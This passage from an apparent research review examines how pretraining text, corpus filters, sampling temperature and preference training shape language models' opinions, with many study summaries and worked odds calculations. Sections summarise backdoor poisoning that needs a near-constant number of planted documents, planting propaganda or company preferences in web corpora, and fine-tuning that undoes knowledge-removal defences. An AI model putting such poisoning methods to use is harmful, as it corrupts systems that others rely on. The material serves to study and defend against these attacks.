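Any contested question has more than one common answer, but the contexts the model matched worst were far more varied, with dozens or hundreds of plausible next tokens. Izzo measured variety by entropy, and some of these contexts had an entropy of about 6 nats, the same as an even choice among 400 tokens. A 70/30 split between two opinions has an entropy of only 0.61. One of the best-matched contexts had an entropy of 0.52, about the same as a 79/21 split, and the model came within 0.01 of the true distribution.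 So a model can reproduce a simple split almost exactly when it has seen the same words often enough, which is consistent with the literal corpus view.

In this case, "often enough" was 5.4 million times. No question about immigration occurs in identical words nearly that often, so a model has to generalise from similar texts. We can't tell from exact counts which texts it treats as similar or how much weight it gives them. Among frequent, varied cases, longer contexts had a smaller mismatch, with a rank correlation of −0.70 between length and distance. This may help with political questions, which usually give the model more context than a markup tag does.

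### Changing the text

The most direct way to find out whether text causes a model's opinions is to change the text and train again. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) did an early version of this in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, using two small models from 2019, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They built six corpora of similar size, one each of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text from news outlets and from Reddit, and removed potentially hateful posts. They continued pretraining each model on each corpus, then tested it on the 62 statements of the political compass, a questionnaire that gives separate social and economic scores from −10 to 10.

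Training on left- or right-leaning text generally moved the models in the same direction as the text. The most striking change was in RoBERTa's social score, which went from 2.97 to −3.03 after training on left-leaning Reddit posts. Most other shifts were fairly small. In separate runs, most models ended further from the centre after training on text from after Donald Trump's rise than after training on text from before it, which suggests that models can also absorb growing polarisation.

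This is causal evidence that the leaning of pretraining text affects a model's answers, but it doesn't show that the effect is proportional to frequency. Each new corpus came almost entirely from one side, so a model that matched only its latest text should have shifted a lot. The small shifts make more sense if the original corpus still has most of the influence on the model's answers, and Feng and colleagues suggest that differences in corpus size and training time may be responsible. But frequency can't be the whole explanation, because Reddit text moved RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points on average and news text by only 0.64, although the corpora were about the same size. Reddit posts may state opinions more openly than news articles do, in which case a count of left-leaning and right-leaning documents would miss much of what the model learns from.

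Fiction from different decades has a similar effect on the characters a model describes. *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books* (2025) tests models fine-tuned on books from a single decade. The version of Llama 3 trained on 1950s books portrayed chief executives as men 60% of the time and as women 8% of the time, compared with 42% and 22% for the 2010s version. The share of mathematicians portrayed as Black fell over the same period, from 28% to 6%. The models probably picked up something specific to the books, since a general idea that later decades are more inclusive should have raised that share. However, these are stereotypes rather than opinions, and the models had already learned from modern text in pretraining.

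### Models trained only on old text

Ending a corpus at a historical date changes nearly all of a model's training text. If the corpus sets a model's values, a model trained only on text from before 1931 should have the attitudes of that text, including many that are now rare.

Several such models exist. The largest described so far is talkie, which has 13 billion parameters. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained it on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). They also trained a "modern twin" on web text, using the same architecture and amount of computation. The pair would be ideal for studying values because the corpus is the main difference between them. The published comparison covers knowledge, language understanding, numeracy and programming, but not attitudes.

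The chat version of talkie is less suitable. Levine and colleagues began its post-training with old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and encyclopedias to keep out modern ideas of how an assistant should behave. They then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge its responses during preference training, and fine-tuned it on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that this makes some of its behaviour anachronistic. An earlier, smaller version answered in listicles after this training. Some later text also got into the corpus, so talkie can identify Franklin Roosevelt as the president in 1936.

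In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) went further to keep modern influence out of post-training. Their model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of text published between 1700 and 1913, about 98% of it from a collection of digitised Harvard library books. The example responses used for fine-tuning could contain only words from a historical source passage, plus a short list of function words such as "the". A modern model still helped write the instructions. Luo and colleagues tested language understanding and knowledge of historical events, but again did not test attitudes.

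*Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) measured the moral views of talkie, a historical model, to prepare for an experiment on how people imagine the past. The study turned 12 old survey questions into unfinished sentences on subjects including contraception, the death penalty and interracial marriage, then sampled 25 completions of each from talkie and from OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The two models took opposite sides on 10 of the 12. One of the talkie completions chosen for the experiment called hitting a misbehaving child "justifiable, because it prevents him from doing worse".

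The corpus view predicts this result, but the comparison exaggerates the effect of the corpus. To get contested moral subjects, the researchers picked four of the items from a pool of questions on which public opinion had changed a great deal. GPT-5.5 is also a commercial assistant with extensive post-training. In 94 of its 300 initial answers, it commented on the question without taking a side, so the researchers made it choose one. The paper is inconsistent about whether talkie's completions came from the base model or the chat version, which matters because Claude helped train the chat version. Giving the same sentences to talkie's base model and its modern twin would remove most of these problems.

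Yakura and colleagues also compared talkie's majority answer with the oldest available result for each of the eight items taken from Gallup polls. The answers matched on five of the eight items, or five of seven if abortion is excluded because the old survey question was too different. Random guessing would match at least five of eight about 36% of the time, so this is hardly evidence of a match. The polls are also later than the model's corpus, since Gallup began asking such questions only in the mid-1930s.

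A test of frequency would have to compare the percentage of a model's answers that take each side with the percentage of people who did. In 1936, Gallup asked Americans whether they approved of a married woman earning money if her husband could support her, and 18% approved while 72% disapproved. A model that matched public opinion would approve in about 20% of the answers in which it took a side. The researchers had 25 completions per item, enough for a rough comparison, but they report only which side talkie usually took.

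The corpus view is about text, so even a perfect match with a poll would not be quite the right evidence for it. Most people in 1930 published nothing, and those who did may have held different opinions from the rest. *Chronologic* (2026), a study of how well models represent the past, warns that modelling a period's texts may not produce a model of the minds that wrote them. Talkie's answers might therefore differ from a poll's results and still closely match its corpus. To find out, someone would have to count the opinions in that corpus, as Ceron and colleagues did for modern corpora.

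### The missing experiment

The best test would vary one opinion's share of the pretraining corpus. Researchers could write documents for and against a policy, matched for length, quality and factual accuracy, then train the same model from scratch several times, with 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of those documents in favour. If a model's opinions match their frequency in the corpus, its support for the policy should rise in step with the share. If the model exaggerates majorities, support should rise slowly at first, then quickly around the midpoint. If the corpus has little effect on opinion, support should barely change. Giving every model the same post-training would then show how much of the difference remains.

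No one appears to have published a pretraining run like this for a general-purpose language model. The closest substitutes add opinions in known proportions at a later stage, as Liu and colleagues did with their eleven mixtures of survey answers. A run would be expensive but not prohibitively so, as the training runs by Tice and colleagues show, and a smaller model than theirs might be enough to tell a straight line from a curve. Choosing the policy could be harder. Researchers could control every document about an invented policy, but the model would still connect it to real politics through the arguments on each side, and might favour the side whose arguments resembled those elsewhere in the corpus.

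## How minority opinions are amplified or suppressed

An opinion that makes up 30% of the text on an issue can gain or lose share several times before it reaches a user. Developers filter the corpus, later training changes the model's probabilities, and the software that picks the model's answers can favour the most likely ones. These changes are easiest to compare as odds. A 70/30 split gives the majority odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33, and each step multiplies those odds or raises them to a power. A model amplifies the majority opinion when that opinion has a larger share of the model's answers than of the training data.

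### Filters that remove some groups' text

Web text includes a lot of spam, pornography and abuse, so developers remove documents using lists of banned words and classifiers that score toxicity or quality. In 2021, Jesse Dodge and colleagues audited C4, a web corpus filtered with such a word list. They found that the list removed non-pornographic text by queer people, sex educators and sex workers. It also removed a disproportionate amount of text in African American Language (AAL), the variety of English that many African Americans speak.

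In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used an automatic classifier to count African American Language (AAL) documents in 12 corpora. They found 447,032 in a version of C4 without the word-list filter and 280,604 in the filtered version. The filter removed 37% of the AAL documents but only about 8% of the whole corpus. If filtering removed 37% of the text expressing an opinion with a 30% share and 8% of the text expressing its rival, the first opinion's share would fall to about 23%.

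Newer filters often have the same bias. Of the 16 language, toxicity and quality filters that Deas and colleagues tested, 13 were more likely to remove African American Language (AAL) than mainstream English. The counts are rough, though. When native speakers checked samples from C4, they found features of AAL in fewer than half of the documents that the classifier had labeled as AAL. Many of the others were lists of search terms and artists' names, so the word list probably removed some text that wasn't anyone's natural writing.

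*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested four filters on sentences that mention people's gender or region of origin. A list of sexual vocabulary flagged 76.8% of the sentences that mention transgender people and 48.5% of those that mention cisgender people. The rates for women and men were 61.4% and 47.3%. All these sentences had already triggered at least one of the four filters, so the list would flag a far smaller share of ordinary text. A list of slurs, by contrast, flagged mentions of transgender people slightly less often than mentions of cisgender people. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) also found that word lists and toxicity classifiers affected women more than any other group.

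Two linguistics students reviewed 500 sentences for Stranisci and colleagues and would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged.

None of this directly measures opinions. Sentences about transgender people can be friendly or hostile, and filtering them changes the balance of attitudes only if it removes a larger share of one kind than the other. One example from Stranisci and colleagues suggests that filters may be largely insensitive to political positions. None of the four filters flagged a sentence accusing the Democratic Party of bringing in foreigners to gain voters, but all three of the guardrails they tested, which are separate models that screen an assistant's inputs and outputs, did flag it. A proper test would count opinions before and after filtering, using counts like those Ceron and colleagues made in finished corpora.

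### How sampling favours the likeliest answer

Suppose a model has learned the 70/30 split exactly, so the odds of the majority answer are 2.33 to 1. Sampling at temperature T raises those odds to the power 1/T. At a temperature of 0.5, they become 2.33² = 5.44 to 1, so the answers split about 84/16. Always taking the most likely answer gives 100/0, and it would do so even if the model had learned 51/49.

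This calculation assumes that each opinion can be stated in only one way. Suppose instead that people express the majority opinion in ten ways, each beginning with a different word and each with a probability of 7%, while everyone who holds the minority opinion begins with the same word. The minority's first word is then the most likely one, at 30%. Software that always picks the most likely word will give the minority opinion every time, and at a temperature of 0.5 the minority opinion will appear in about 65% of answers. An opinion that people repeat in fixed wording therefore has an advantage over one that they phrase freely.

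Resetting the temperature to 1 undoes this kind of sharpening, but it can't restore variety that post-training has removed from the probabilities. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes an experiment in which supervised fine-tuning preserved the diversity of answers and DPO reduced it. After preference training, between 40% and 79% of TruthfulQA questions got answers that all meant the same thing. These questions are about common misconceptions, so some of the lost answers were presumably false. On a contested political question, the same loss would remove opinions that many people hold.

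### Preference training and divided raters

An early sign of this problem appeared in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar et al., 2023). It introduced OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans, to compare models' answers with those of different groups. Models trained with human feedback tended to give only the dominant view of certain groups. One of them, text-davinci-003, expressed approval of Joe Biden more than 99% of the time.

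Training on human preferences can eliminate an answer that nearly half of raters prefer. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical case in which 51% of raters prefer one answer and 49% prefer another. A reward model that represents these raters perfectly will score the first answer slightly higher. Without the KL penalty, the trained model will then give only that answer. Xiao and colleagues call this preference collapse.

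The penalty prevents complete collapse but introduces another bias. Reward models commonly assume that the share of people who prefer A to B is

e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

so the reward gap between A and B is the logarithm of the raters' odds. With this gap, the reweighting formula becomes

new odds = starting odds × (raters' odds)^β

where a larger β means a weaker penalty. If the starting model and the raters are both split 70/30 and β is 1, the new odds are 2.33 × 2.33 = 5.44, or 84/16 again. The majority has counted twice, through the starting model and through the reward. A model that started at 50/50 would have matched the raters exactly.

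A weaker penalty makes the distortion much larger. With β = 10, a model that starts at 50/50 ends up producing the majority opinion about 60% of the time if the raters are split 51/49, and more than 99.9% of the time if they are split 70/30.

Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the usual penalty with a term that rewards variety, so that the ideal model divides its answers in the same proportions as the raters. In tests on two small models, a version of this method reduced the mismatch between the trained model and the reward model by 29% and 41%. Even a model that matched perfectly would reproduce the raters' opinions, which may differ from those of the public or those found in the corpus.

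Models may also lose diversity because of what raters like. In 2025, Jiayi Zhang and colleagues proposed that people prefer familiar, typical text, a tendency they called typicality bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) summarises their evidence: annotators tend to favour responses that a base model considers likelier, even when the alternatives are equally correct. More preference data doesn't help, because the preferences themselves are biased.

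The reweighting formula shows how this affects the model. Suppose the reward for a response is its quality plus α log π₀(y), where π₀(y) is its probability before training and α is the strength of the raters' taste for typical text. The trained model is then

π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + αβ) × exp(β × quality)

When two answers are of equal quality, training raises the odds between them to the power 1 + αβ. If αβ is 1, training squares the odds, so a 70/30 split becomes 84/16. Sampling the original model at a temperature of 0.5 would have the same effect, but training builds the change into the model. Sampling the trained model at 0.5 squares the odds again, to 2.33⁴, or about 30 to 1, which reduces the minority answer's share to about 3%.

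It is less clear how strongly typicality bias affects opinions. The bias applies to whole responses, so a response that states an unpopular view in ordinary prose may seem more typical than one that states a popular view in strange prose. Bhatia and colleagues found that the two answers in a standard preference pair usually take similar positions, so the bias may rarely affect which opinion is preferred.

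The missing answers may still be recoverable. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a technique called verbalized sampling, which prompts the model to write several possible answers with a probability for each and then draws one at random. Not all later training reduces variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that some models were less varied than their target text and others were more varied, and that further supervised fine-tuning brought both kinds closer to the target.

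### Training on eleven mixtures of opinion

Liu and colleagues ran the most systematic test of amplification. They used OpinionQA questions on which two groups of Americans give different majority answers, and compared three pairs of groups: Democrats and Republicans, college graduates and people with at most a high-school education, and evangelical Protestants and everyone else. For each pair, they trained on half of the questions (the "covered" questions), with 25 rewordings of each, and left out the rest (the "uncovered" questions). They varied the share of examples that had the first group's answer as the target from 0% to 100%, in steps of 10 percentage points.

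All these mixtures were post-training data, so the results can only suggest what would happen if a pretraining corpus contained them.

The researchers trained base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B along five paths. Every path began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and four added DPO, GRPO or both. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is a form of RL that compares several answers to the same prompt and reinforces the better ones. In the main experiment, the last stage of each path used an uneven mixture, while any earlier stages used a balanced one.

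If n₁ is the number of questions on which a model gives the first group's majority answer, and n₂ the number on which it gives the second group's, the agreement score is

A = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

Let p be the first group's share of the training examples and A the model's agreement score. The amplification score is A − p when p is above 0.5 and p − A when p is below 0.5, so it is positive whenever the model exaggerates the majority. For example, after SFT on a mixture with 60% Democratic answers, Llama had an agreement score of 0.72 and an amplification score of 0.72 − 0.60 = 0.12, or 12 percentage points. With 40% Democratic answers, its agreement score was 0.26 and its amplification score was 0.40 − 0.26 = 0.14, or 14 points.

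The table averages the published amplification scores over the nine combinations of model and group pair, in percentage points.

| Training path | Covered questions | Range, covered | Uncovered questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 15.4 | 13.2 to 17.3 | −5.0 |
| SFT, DPO | 16.5 | 13.6 to 18.0 | −6.6 |
| SFT, GRPO | 8.9 | 1.1 to 15.2 | −7.7 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | 12.9 | −5.7 to 17.6 | −8.8 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | 4.4 | 0.2 to 8.4 | −10.3 |

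On covered questions, every path amplified the majority opinion on average, and only one of the 45 individual scores was negative. Amplification persisted when the researchers mixed in general training data, used different random seeds or started from instruction-tuned models.

Some of this amplification comes from the scoring. Liu and colleagues recorded only the option with the highest probability, which is equivalent to always sampling the top answer. A model that learned a 60/40 split perfectly on every question would have an agreement score of 1, the highest possible amplification.

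The researchers anticipated this objection and repeated the analysis with a score that uses the model's full probabilities. Amplification became smaller but didn't disappear. However, the second score measures whether the model is closer to one group's survey answers or the other's, and on many questions the groups barely differ. Suppose 55% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans choose option A, and a model gives A a probability of 60%, exactly matching a 60/40 training mixture. The model gets the maximum score of 1 because 60% is above even the Democrats' 55%. So neither score can show whether SFT changed the proportions or reproduced them.

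The models' confidence was below 0.25 after SFT on a balanced mixture, on a scale where 0 means equal probability for all options and 1 means certainty. It was about 0.7 when DPO followed SFT, and above 0.9 when GRPO followed DPO. An ideal predictor trained on balanced data would be unsure, so SFT seems to have kept much of the disagreement in its data, while DPO pushed the model towards one answer on each question. This difference may not matter much to users, because an assistant that always gives its most probable answer will hide the minority view in both cases.

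The weak amplification on the path ending in DPO and then GRPO is also less encouraging than it looks. GRPO learns from differences in reward between sampled answers, and a model that DPO has made very confident will give nearly the same answer each time, which leaves little to learn from. With 80% Democratic answers in the final stage, Llama's agreement score on this path was only 0.74, probably because the model hardly responded to the new mixture and stayed close to its balanced starting point.

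Amplification largely disappeared when the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, and agreement scores roughly followed the mixture. The models were still almost certain of each final answer, so their opinions varied between questions. Reasoning may reduce amplification because the opinion forms gradually over many words, so choosing the most likely token at each step no longer guarantees the more common opinion, as in the earlier example with ten openings.

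On questions that the training didn't mention, the models moved towards the majority's side, but the effect levelled off once the majority's share passed about 70%. A small minority could therefore keep more than its share of the answers to these questions, perhaps because the models relied more on what they had learned before.

An amplified preference can be hard to remove. A second round of SFT on roughly balanced data removed it, while DPO on balanced data mostly kept it. DPO could usually restore balance, but if the preference was strong, the data had to contain a clear majority of opposing answers. When training ended with DPO and then GRPO, no data mixture in the final stage restored balance for four of the eleven Llama models and eight of the eleven OLMo models.

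Liu and colleagues found that models trained on another model's answers inherited only a little of its preference. They used pairs of Llama teachers with opposite leanings, whose agreement scores on covered questions differed by about 63 points on average. They trained smaller student models on the teachers' answers to 5,000 questions about mathematics, general knowledge or common sense. Students of opposite teachers consistently differed in the same direction as their teachers, but by less than a tenth as much. The average difference was 1.5 to 5.6 points, depending on the student model.

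### Models trained on model output

Small losses in a minority opinion's share can accumulate if models learn from text that earlier models wrote. Suppose a model has learned a 70/30 split of opinion and answers at a temperature of 0.7, and each later model learns the split in the previous model's answers exactly and answers at the same temperature. The majority's share rises to 77% in the first model's answers, 85% in the second's, 92% in the third's and above 99% by the fifth's.

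Adding human text to each new corpus can stop this process before the minority opinion disappears. If half of each new corpus is human writing with the original 70/30 split, the majority's share of the corpus settles at about 78%, and the minority's share falls from 30% to about 22%.

Very rare opinions can disappear even without sharpening. If one text in a thousand expresses an opinion, about 37% of random samples of 1,000 texts will contain no example of it. A model that learns only from such a sample has no evidence that anyone holds the opinion, and neither do later models that learn from its answers. Liu and colleagues cite several studies of bias amplification in models trained on their own outputs, beginning with 2023 work by Rohan Taori and Tatsunori Hashimoto.

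Model-written summaries of human opinions could also underrepresent minority views. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 1,000 opinions on each policy question and asked participants whether they thought most Americans would disagree with them. Models then summarised the opinions. On the two questions examined in detail, every model's summaries represented the self-described minority less well than the other participants. The researchers attribute part of the gap to the small number of minority responses. The minority opinions were already in the prompt, so a better pretraining corpus might not have helped.

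### When rare text has a large effect

Some rare text influences a model far more than its share of the corpus would suggest. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. They pretrained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens. They needed nearly the same number of planted documents to install a backdoor in each model, even though the largest corpus was about 40 times the size of the smallest.

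Rare text has the most influence when it appears in a distinctive context, because its influence depends on conditional frequency, or how often a continuation follows that context. If only a few hundred documents contain a certain context, they supply all the evidence about what follows it, however large the rest of the corpus is. On a widely discussed subject such as immigration, 300 new documents would have much less influence, since they would make up only 0.3% of a set of 100,000.

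State propaganda can meet the same conditions as backdoors, which are an extreme case. Waight and colleagues searched an open dataset for material scripted or curated by the Chinese state. They found matches in 1.64% of the Chinese-language documents, but in as many as 24% of those that mention certain political leaders or institutions. The second figure matters more when someone asks about those leaders. State media also repeats its wording, which makes its phrases easier to learn. Commercial models completed distinctive phrases from this material correctly 3% to 10% of the time, and *state media llm*, a follow-up by one of the researchers, found substantially higher rates in newer models.

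Waight and colleagues also tested whether such text changes a model's answers. They continued pretraining Llama 2 13B on state-coordinated media. After only 6,400 documents, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than those of the original model nearly 80% of the time. This shows that the text can cause the change, though documents added at the end of training may have more influence than the same documents scattered through a corpus.

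The evidence on commercial models is weaker. In 75.3% of comparisons, human raters judged the Chinese answer about China's leaders and institutions more favourable than the English one. Across 37 countries, models also tended to describe governments more favourably in the languages of places with less press freedom. These results fit the explanation, but other differences between languages, including in post-training, could contribute.

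Governments can also remove competing text. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a report on a multilingual model, says that Russian-language web pages on some subjects disproportionately express the state's view because Russian law suppresses the alternatives. The model's developers therefore filter Russian text more strictly than other text. In languages with little text online, state media can make up a large share of what is available. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that it makes up 17.8% of the web data in Uyghur. A model that matched such a corpus perfectly would reproduce the government's position as if it were public opinion.

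Outsiders may also be able to add propaganda to pretraining data. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) concluded from simulations that opinions planted on public web pages could pass developers' filters and enter a pretraining corpus. They also trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on corpora in which at most 0.1% of the text favoured one of two rival companies. The base models shifted clearly towards that company. Text comparing two particular companies is rare, so the corpora probably contained little other text to counteract the planted text.

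Later training weakened the effect, especially in larger models. After supervised fine-tuning on ordinary conversations, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift, while one with 709 million parameters kept less than 15%. Even the largest of these models is tiny by current standards, so it isn't clear whether the trend continues at larger sizes.

A distinctive context can also help a model reproduce a minority community's opinions, as in the earlier example of the two forums. But most questions to an assistant don't resemble the community's forum or dialect, so the model will rarely express those opinions. Filters that remove a community's dialect or vocabulary would also remove the contexts in which its opinions are the majority.

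## What removing harmful text from the corpus changes

Developers accept some damage from filtering because they expect a cleaner corpus to produce a better-behaved model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a common routine. Beam's developers removed explicit content and personal information from the pretraining data, relied on post-training for the rest of their safety work, and planned to add filters for specific harms. On the corpus view, deleting text that expresses bad attitudes should improve a model's values. On the later-training view, it should make little difference to the finished model. On the repertoire view, deletion should help only if the deleted text contributed to the character that post-training selects.

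Developers may filter a corpus to keep a model from acquiring knowledge, such as how to carry out a dangerous procedure, or attitudes, such as contempt for a group or a willingness to deceive. The evidence that filtering works is much stronger for knowledge.

### Removing knowledge

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models ignorant of areas of biology that someone could misuse. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text on those subjects.

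Their filter has two stages. The first flags any document that contains at least two terms from a specialist word list, which a language model extracted from 24,453 documents on the subject. In the second, a small classifier determines which flagged documents to remove. About 92% of pretraining documents are not flagged, so running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used for training. The strictest version skips the classifier and removes every flagged document, which was 8.4% of pretraining documents. The researchers repeated some of the remaining text so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

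The standard multiple-choice test can overstate what a model knows, because always picking the longest answer scores 46%, while random guessing would score 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models scored at about chance on that version, and their general knowledge and common sense showed no apparent decline.

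The gap in knowledge also persisted through further training. The researchers fine-tuned the models on the missing subject matter for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted relearning it more than ten times as well as models protected by existing post-training methods, which suppress knowledge without removing it. One of those methods, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen subject. It quickly stopped working when the researchers fine-tuned the model on unrelated Wikipedia text, but the same training did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models.

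The filtered models could still use a passage containing the answer when the prompt included one, so a model that can search the web could find the information that filtering removed. Circuit breaking prevented the models from using such passages, but no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with them. And 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is not many for a determined attacker. O'Brien and colleagues think good training data would be a bigger obstacle, since the dataset and tests they used had cost more than $200,000 to make.

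The researchers also tried adding documents with false information about the subject, hoping to make relearning harder still. This gave no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' test scores. The researchers suspect the documents made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

Removing whole documents discards harmless text and misses short harmful passages in otherwise harmless documents. Models can learn from such passages, just as GPT-2 picked up some French from phrases scattered through English web pages. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of biology, a closely related subject. Their classifier uses the words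 on both sides of each token, because "virus" can be a medical term or a computer security term. Training then either excludes the medical tokens from the loss or replaces them with a placeholder.

Rathi and Radford measured the effect by estimating how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as badly as a filtered one. When placeholders replaced the medical tokens, the unfiltered model needed about one 7,000th of the computation used to train their largest filtered model, which had 1.8 billion parameters. When whole documents were removed, it needed about one 30th. Both effects grew with model size from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The filtered models scored near chance on medical exam questions and slightly worse than unfiltered models on biology, but were not noticeably worse in other subjects. Fine-tuning a model trained with placeholders to match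 an unfiltered model took 13 times as much medical text as fine-tuning one treated with a leading method for erasing knowledge after pretraining.

### Removing attitudes

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that these results don't carry over to tendencies such as toxicity or compliance with harmful requests. Precise knowledge comes from a small subset of documents, and a model that hasn't seen them can't easily guess what they contained. But a model can write an insult using words it learned from harmless text, because an insult requires no special facts. When the researchers tested models from SafeLM, a project that filters and rewrites harmful text, the filtered versions did not consistently resist fine-tuning attacks better than unfiltered ones.

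The reweighting formula suggests another reason for the difference. Suppose a filter removes 90% of the text that expresses some attitude, and removes nothing else. An ideal predictor's odds of expressing that attitude fall by a factor of ten. A weighted reward gap of ln 10 (about 2.3) would have the same effect without any change to the corpus, and an equal gap in the other direction would undo the filter. Reward can't restore a missing fact as easily, because RL only reinforces answers that the model produces.

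Filtering out toxic text makes base models less toxic, but it also makes them worse at recognising toxicity. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) documented this trade-off early on, using 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters trained on different versions of two public corpora. The researchers removed every document that scored above a chosen threshold on an automatic toxicity measure designed for online comments. Stricter filters increased both effects, and the loss in recognition persisted even after the researchers fine-tuned the models for that task. The models that recognised toxicity best were trained on a corpus with its *least* toxic documents removed.

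The strictest toxicity filter left 61% of the documents, and performance on unrelated question-answering tasks fell by 2.7% on average. Longpre and colleagues note that the smaller corpus might be responsible. But a filter for writing quality left only 46% of the documents and slightly improved performance on the same tasks, so the amount of text can't be the only factor.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, avoided this problem by adding toxic text to a fixed amount of clean text. They trained models with a billion parameters on about 20 billion tokens from C4, the filtered web corpus, plus posts from the anonymous forum 4chan. The posts made up 0% to 25% of the total, in steps of five percentage points.

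Their hypothesis was that a model needs plenty of examples of toxicity to represent it separately from other things. A network usually has more features to represent than it has dimensions in its activations, so the features' directions overlap. If vᵢ is the direction of feature i, with length 1, Li and colleagues define its entanglement as

Eᵢ = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other features j

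The value is 0 if the direction is at right angles to every other, and 1 if it lies along the same line as another. With N features in M dimensions, where N is larger than M, at least one feature must have an entanglement of

√[(N − M) / ((N − 1)M)]

or more. The researchers built a toy network with 12 features and 4 dimensions, which gives a minimum of √(8/44), or 0.43. In practice its features averaged about 0.8. Features that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the rest, and their entanglement fell towards the average as the researchers added examples. If toxicity behaves the same way, a model that has seen little of it will represent it along with unrelated concepts, and suppressing it will damage those too.

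Results from the full-sized models gave some support for this. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect toxic text from the activations of different parts of the network. Adding 25% toxic text to the pretraining corpus raised the probes' average accuracy by only about one percentage point, but it increased the number of parts where a probe could detect toxic text well.

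The effect on behaviour was much larger. The table gives the average toxicity of the models' continuations of one set of prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Correction applied | Clean corpus | Corpus with 10% toxic text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
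| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Training on toxic text made the model more toxic before any correction, as the corpus view predicts. After every correction, however, it was less toxic than the model trained without toxic text. The fine-tuning and DPO datasets were general-purpose and not built to reduce toxicity.

Strong steering made the toxic-trained model much worse at predicting ordinary text (its loss rose from 2.62 to 3.23), so its toxicity score of 2.6 is less impressive than it looks. Weak steering gives a fairer comparison. It left that model with a loss of 2.65 and a toxicity of 16.3, both lower than the clean model's 2.88 and 19.8 under strong steering. The benefit of training on toxic text was greatest when it made up about 10% to 15% of the corpus, and shrank beyond that.

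Supervised fine-tuning improved scores by less than two points. Li and colleagues also attacked the models with prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. With strong steering, the attacks succeeded 46% of the time on the clean model and 38.5% on the other, but with only 200 prompts, the gap could easily be due to chance. The models are small, and the scores measure abusive language, which is only loosely related to what a model would endorse or do.

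*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) tested small models on a small corpus in which 3.39% of sentences were toxic or hateful. Deleting those sentences significantly reduced the models' measured bias and slightly harmed performance. Deleting the same number of harmless sentences harmed performance equally but reduced bias less, so the toxic content was responsible for the extra reduction. This well-controlled result supports the corpus view, but bias was measured during pretraining, so the result doesn't show what would remain after post-training.

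Rewriting toxic text is an alternative to deleting it. In the same study, having Llama 3.3 70B rewrite the toxic sentences reduced bias surprisingly little, perhaps because the new text carried Llama's own biases. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) used a different rewriting method, which substantially reduced toxicity but slightly lowered the quality of the models' writing.

### Why the results disagree

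Filtering text to change a model's behaviour has had mixed results, even in recent, carefully matched experiments. Tice and colleagues removed discussion of AI from the corpus, and their base model's rate of misaligned choices fell from 45% to 31%. Minder and colleagues excluded harmful text in general and saw little or no gain in safety.

Poor classifiers may be part of the reason. Minder and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 re-rate 975 documents that their classifier had put in its most severe category. Claude gave only 2.7% of them the same rating and rated 61% benign, including safety data sheets, spam and source code. The filter was removing a lot of harmless text, and the corpus may have contained too little seriously harmful text for its removal to matter much. The audit didn't cover harmful documents that the classifier had missed.

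But crude filters have worked elsewhere. Tice and colleagues used word lists that flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, and the strictest filter in *Deep Ignorance* was also a word list. Rathi and Radford found that even a weak classifier can filter effectively, given enough pretraining, if developers set it to remove borderline text as well. Filtering toxic text this aggressively could remove the examples a model needs to recognise toxicity.

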